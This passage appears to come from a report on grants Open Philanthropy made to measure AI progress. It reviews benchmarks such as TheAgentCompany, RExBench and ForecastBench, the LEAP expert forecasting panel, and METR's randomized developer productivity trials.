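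Scores have since risen a good deal. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 of the tasks. With only a command line, Opus 4.8 completed 50.6% at about 37 cents per task, and GPT-5.5 completed 47.7% at about 56 cents. The paper also tested each model with 60 purpose-built tools and no command line. Opus 4.8 then completed 24.1%, almost exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed in 2024.

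The scores aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones because Mak and colleagues repaired the simulated coworkers, which had sometimes missed messages or ended conversations too soon. The repairs probably made some tasks easier. Even so, the rise from 24% to 30% to 51% over 21 months looks much more like the continuous scale Open Philanthropy wanted than the sudden jump on CVE-Bench, the hacking test from Illinois.

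TheAgentCompany also has fairly good construct validity. A later benchmark, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), builds on it because TheAgentCompany's environment is closer to real applications than those of other benchmarks. However, Xu and colleagues mostly relied on their own ideas of what people in these jobs do. They also could not afford to have human professionals attempt the tasks, so nobody knows whether an ordinary employee would complete 95% of them or 70%.

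The benchmark is weakest on consequence, because an agent could complete all 175 tasks and a sceptic could still reasonably doubt that it could replace any worker. The team kept the tasks fairly straightforward so that programs could grade them, and left out work such as designing a system or thinking of a new product.

### Grants to people who build agents

Neubig also co-founded All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands, an open-source coding agent originally called OpenDevin. In July 2024 a forum user called defun objected to his grant and Narasimhan's in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*. Narasimhan's LinkedIn profile gave his goal as building intelligent agents. Defun took this to mean that a funder worried about AI risk was paying people to advance AI capabilities. One commenter suggested that the Carnegie Mellon money was directly funding OpenDevin.

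The case against the Narasimhan grant was stronger than the one defun made. Open Philanthropy had named ReAct and Reflexion, two influential agent designs, as examples of work the call would not fund, and Narasimhan co-authored both. He also helped create SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, but it came out before the call, so it can't be a product of the grant.

Max Nadeau, who presented Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals at the November 2023 webinar, said applicants would have to put some work into a capable agent to show what existing models could do. He expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement.

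Replying to defun, Owen Cotton-Barratt saw nothing wrong in principle with paying someone for useful work when they also do harmful work. The risk is that the money subsidises the harmful part, but with a benchmark a funder can easily check whether the recipient delivered. He also thought "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, because it includes some of the most valuable research as well as some of the most dangerous. He was still mildly sceptical of the two grants, mostly because he expected projects like these to produce underwhelming results. Another commenter thought the grants were probably poor value if they drew one extra person into AI safety within a year, but almost certainly good value if they drew ten.

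The evidence from TheAgentCompany partly supports both sides. Its creators spent their 3,000 hours on tasks and scoring, and they tested existing releases of OpenHands, so Nadeau's expectation seems to have been correct. But several of them had also worked on OpenHands, and the project gave them a detailed list of the agent's weaknesses, including the pop-up problem. A variant of OpenHands was on the benchmark's leaderboard by June 2025. The grant therefore probably helped improve an agent, but only modestly, because the OpenHands developers already had SWE-bench and other tests.

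### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

Hashimoto's grant was for a large-scale experiment on whether LLM agents can come up with research projects. Two papers by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Hashimoto fit that description closely, so the grant probably supported them.

The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language and AI. Forty-nine of them each wrote a project proposal on one of seven topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up papers on the same topics, generated about 4,000 short ideas for each, removed the duplicates, which left about 200 per topic, and ranked the rest. The team then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from people. On a scale from 1 to 10, the agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' averaged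 4.84. Reviewers thought the agent's ideas were slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested how well ideas from the first study worked in practice. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The LLM's ideas no longer led, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures, though 43 projects are too few to be confident that the human ideas were better.

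The second experiment is a rare direct check of construct validity, and the first did poorly on it. Reviewers had judged how promising an idea sounded, which proved a poor guide to how well it worked. The experiments are consequential and use a fine scale, but they are hardly a benchmark. The follow-up took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work, so nobody will repeat it for every new model, and its results concern ideas from a model released in 2024. The two studies are closer in design to the trials that Open Philanthropy had reserved for its impacts call.

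### Extending published research

Good Ventures describes the Boston University grant as funding a test of how well LLMs perform academic machine learning research. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from Kim and Schuster's team, appears to be the result. It tests whether agents can implement a research idea they are given. The agent receives a published paper, its code and an expert's instructions for a new experiment that builds on it. The agent changes the code, then a program runs it and compares the results with those from the researchers' own version. The researchers kept their solutions private, so a model can't have memorised them.

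Edwards, Lee and colleagues tested nine agents. The best succeeded about a quarter of the time, and none reached 40% even with hints from the experts. These results are from 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

RExBench does well on construct validity because its tasks involve extending real papers, which is everyday work for many doctoral students. Its scale is less continuous, since there are only 12 tasks and each success moves the score by about eight percentage points. However, the team also records whether the agent's code runs and whether it edited the right files. An expert decides what to try and explains how, so a perfect score would show that an agent can carry out someone else's plan. An agent would also have to choose worthwhile experiments before it could hugely accelerate AI research, which was the impact Open Philanthropy had in mind.

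The largest of the eleven grants has a wider scope. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes reproducible research, two years of funding to test whether LLMs can conduct, evaluate and replicate studies. The award was made in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*.

### Forecasting

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 to work with Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. This was a third of the minimum it had expected to pay for a benchmark. The grant probably led to ForecastBench, because most of the benchmark's creators worked at the institute, and two of the others, Chen Yueh-Han and Danny Halawi, had already written a paper on LLM forecasting with Steinhardt.

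*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of memorised answers by asking only about future events, so no answer is known when a forecaster submits a prediction. A program generates the benchmark's 1,000 questions and regularly updates them. For comparison, the researchers put 200 of the questions to expert forecasters and members of the public.

A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2024 the expert forecasters clearly beat the best LLM. By October 2025 the institute put the best LLM at 0.101 and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments,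 at 0.081. It expected LLMs to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

ForecastBench has the smoothest scale of the benchmarks here, since even a small gain in accuracy improves the score. The other two Cs are harder to assess. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for including questions of little relevance, such as the future ratings of professional chess players. It is also unclear what would follow if an LLM matched the superforecasters. Governments and investors would find it useful, but a sceptic about automation might not change their mind about anything besides forecasting.

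FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting and research agents, received its grant in March 2024 on the understanding that the benchmark would be free to the public, according to Good Ventures' *FutureSearch*. In 2025 it released *Bench to the Future*, which tests agents with questions about events that have already happened. The agent can search only stored web pages from before the outcome was known. Testers get a score immediately instead of waiting months, but each new model may have learned the outcomes in training, so the questions go out of date. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) instead uses questions about events in a simulated world.

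FutureSearch's researchers also produced a benchmark closer to what the call described. In *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) criticized existing benchmarks for testing errands, such as ordering a pizza, instead of paid work. They used eight messy tasks from their own customers in finance and consulting, and gave partial credit. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did substantially better than those built on GPT-4o. The best design was a version of ReAct that could delegate subtasks to other agents. Eight tasks are very few, but they came from paying customers, which is stronger evidence of economic value than TheAgentCompany offers. The grant was for forecasting, so it may not have paid for this work.

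## Surveys, trials and expert forecasts

A benchmark can show that an agent is able to do a piece of office work, but not whether offices use it or whether their staff get more done when they do. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund other kinds of evidence through the impacts call, and its suggestions included these:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show that a benchmark can't |
|---|---|
| Randomized trials of people working with and without AI | Whether AI makes them faster or better, once they have spent time checking its output |
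| Polls of a random sample of the public | How many people use LLMs, and for what |
| Interviews with firms that build, sell or deploy agents | Why an agent that does well in tests fails in a business |
| Collections of real cases, for example from Reddit | Uses and failures that no test designer thought of |
| Economic indicators, such as LLM revenue and real interest rates | Whether customers pay, and whether investors expect faster growth |
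| Forecasts conditional on benchmark scores | What experts think would happen in the world if agents reached a given score |

Two earlier trials could serve as templates. In GitHub's trial, programmers using its Copilot assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour, compared with two hours for those without it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants, who did many tasks faster and better than a control group but did some worse. A test of GPT-4 alone could easily miss the worse performance, because it depends on when people choose to trust the model.

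### Where the $2 million went

Three grants are clearly linked to the call. The smallest, $115,887, went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities for surveys and interviews, led by David Moss, on how various groups use and perceive LLMs at work and in daily life (Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use*). It covered two of the call's suggestions, polls and interviews, though the interviews weren't specifically with firms deploying agents.

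The Forecasting Research Institute received the other two. In April 2024 it was awarded $125,000 for a three-month project on "red-line evaluations", according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations*. A red line is a limit an AI system should not cross, such as having a dangerous ability. The institute would turn such limits into tests with clear criteria and forecast the results. Accurate forecasts would give developers some notice before they had to add safeguards. Neither this project nor the Rethink Priorities one has an obvious published result that names the grant.

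The institute's larger grant was $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. Cotra has said that the panel came out of the impacts call, and the call's closing notice lists a forthcoming panel of this kind among its grants, but Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* doesn't mention the call.

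These grants total about $1.31 million, leaving nearly $700,000 unaccounted for. A $550,000 grant to Sage for public demonstrations of what AI can do may account for most of the remainder. Open Philanthropy does not link that grant to the call, but in the call it praised earlier demonstrations by Sage as an example of what it wanted.

The institute therefore received about 60% of the money. Ezra Karger, who leads the panel's research, was among the people Open Philanthropy thanked for discussions that helped shape the call, so the institute helped describe the work it was later paid to do. With so few applicants, one organisation could easily have received most of the money even without that involvement.

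### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

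Each survey has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and superforecasters earn $1,000. The superforecasters nonetheless spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the experts.

The institute listed about 4,000 experts it wanted to survey, but only 280 of them completed a survey. The other 59 respondents joined by other routes, such as recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the target group. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't record, such as a particular interest in forecasting.

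The institute writes detailed rules in advance for deciding each answer, and it pays prizes for accuracy. It uses "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one example. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score, where lower is better, is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

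The expected score is lowest when the reported probability *q* equals the believed probability *p*. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100% to sound decisive.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so the institute plans to find out who does well on short-term questions and then look at what those people expect in the long run. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores are also good at predicting society 15 years ahead. The panel will take years to test that assumption.

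### What the experts expect

In the first three surveys, from 2025, the median expert expected large changes by 2030, though much smaller ones than the heads of AI companies were predicting. AI would assist with 18% of US work hours and consume 7% of US electricity. White-collar employment would still grow by 2%, compared with 6.8% if recent trends continued. Members of the public expected less, putting AI-assisted work at 10% of hours. (The figure for work hours needs some care. The survey gave a starting level of 2%, which the researchers who had produced it later revised to somewhere between 1.6% and 6.6%.)

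The experts disagreed widely, but their forecasts differed little by profession. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the four expert groups in pairs, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 5%. Economists were no more sceptical than people who work in AI. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

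One widely quoted result was wrong as first presented. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can surpass the best human minds. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and announcement after a forum user called titotal and others explained the problem, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

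The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) also comes from LEAP and covers its eighth survey, held in April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

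The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first, about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts put the chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity at 70%, up from 63% in the first survey. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as experts did, and the public hardly changed theirs.

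Open Philanthropy had particularly wanted forecasts conditional on benchmark scores. Two surveys in the summer of 2026 came close, but they asked what would happen if progress by 2030 was "slow" or "rapid". In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. These are some of the median expert's answers, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

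| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The scenarios mix programming, novels, household robots and much else, so readers can't tell from any benchmark score which one the world is in. A forecasting question that began "if agents complete 90% of TheAgentCompany" would have been easier to use, though experts might have found it harder to answer.

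The experts' growth forecasts are directly relevant to the dispute that prompted the two calls. Even if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be more than double the recent rate but far below the explosive growth that some of the people most worried about AI expect.

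### How the early forecasts compare with events

Mathematics has been the clearest surprise. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, and a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less. The median for 2040 was 60%. In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced that they had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. If the institute resolves its question as "yes", a forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

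Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, also climbed quickly. The best score was 19% when LEAP first asked about it, and the median expert expected 75% by 2030. It had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews a separate survey. Forecasters in that survey were very close on FrontierMath, with a median of 40%, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, Stanford's hacking benchmark.

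The eighth survey asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported just over 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

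The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order came close to meeting the forecast's terms but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

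A 20% forecast should come true one time in five, so the Riemann hypothesis forecast alone doesn't show that the experts were poorly calibrated. But these comparisons all suggest that the median expert underestimated the pace of progress, at least in what AI can do. They are not a fair sample, because a famous proof is reported immediately, while a change in work hours takes years to measure. LEAP's adoption forecasts could still prove about right, or too high.

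AI may also take over some of the forecasting. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September it launched a dashboard on which several LLMs estimate the chance of catastrophes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). LLMs can update such estimates far more often than a monthly panel can, but they can't replace LEAP as a record of what human experts believe.

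### Why the call drew so little interest

Cotra blamed the weak response on the difficulty of measuring AI outside benchmarks. Part of the difficulty, she told 80,000 Hours, is that a good measure must warn people early enough to act and be realistic enough that a sceptic can't dismiss it. Benchmarks give early warning but are easy to dismiss, and more convincing evidence, such as a jump in a company's productivity, arrives late. She thinks the most flexible tool available may be to ask people for predictions, have them explain how these connect to their wider views, and check who was right. LEAP is an attempt to do this.

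She also wants many more trials. AI companies could give a new product to some of their teams before others and compare the results, and researchers could measure whether a solar-panel factory that has thoroughly adopted AI makes panels faster.

### METR's developer trial

METR published the best-known trial of this kind in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The gap between their estimates and the measured result is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

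The trial covered only programmers who knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools from early 2025. Cotra was glad to have the result but told 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect it to remain true.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial will get harder to run.

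METR ran the first trial and paid the programmers. There is no evidence that the impacts call contributed to it. The call had closed more than a year before the results came out, and Cotra had ruled METR out as an applicant.
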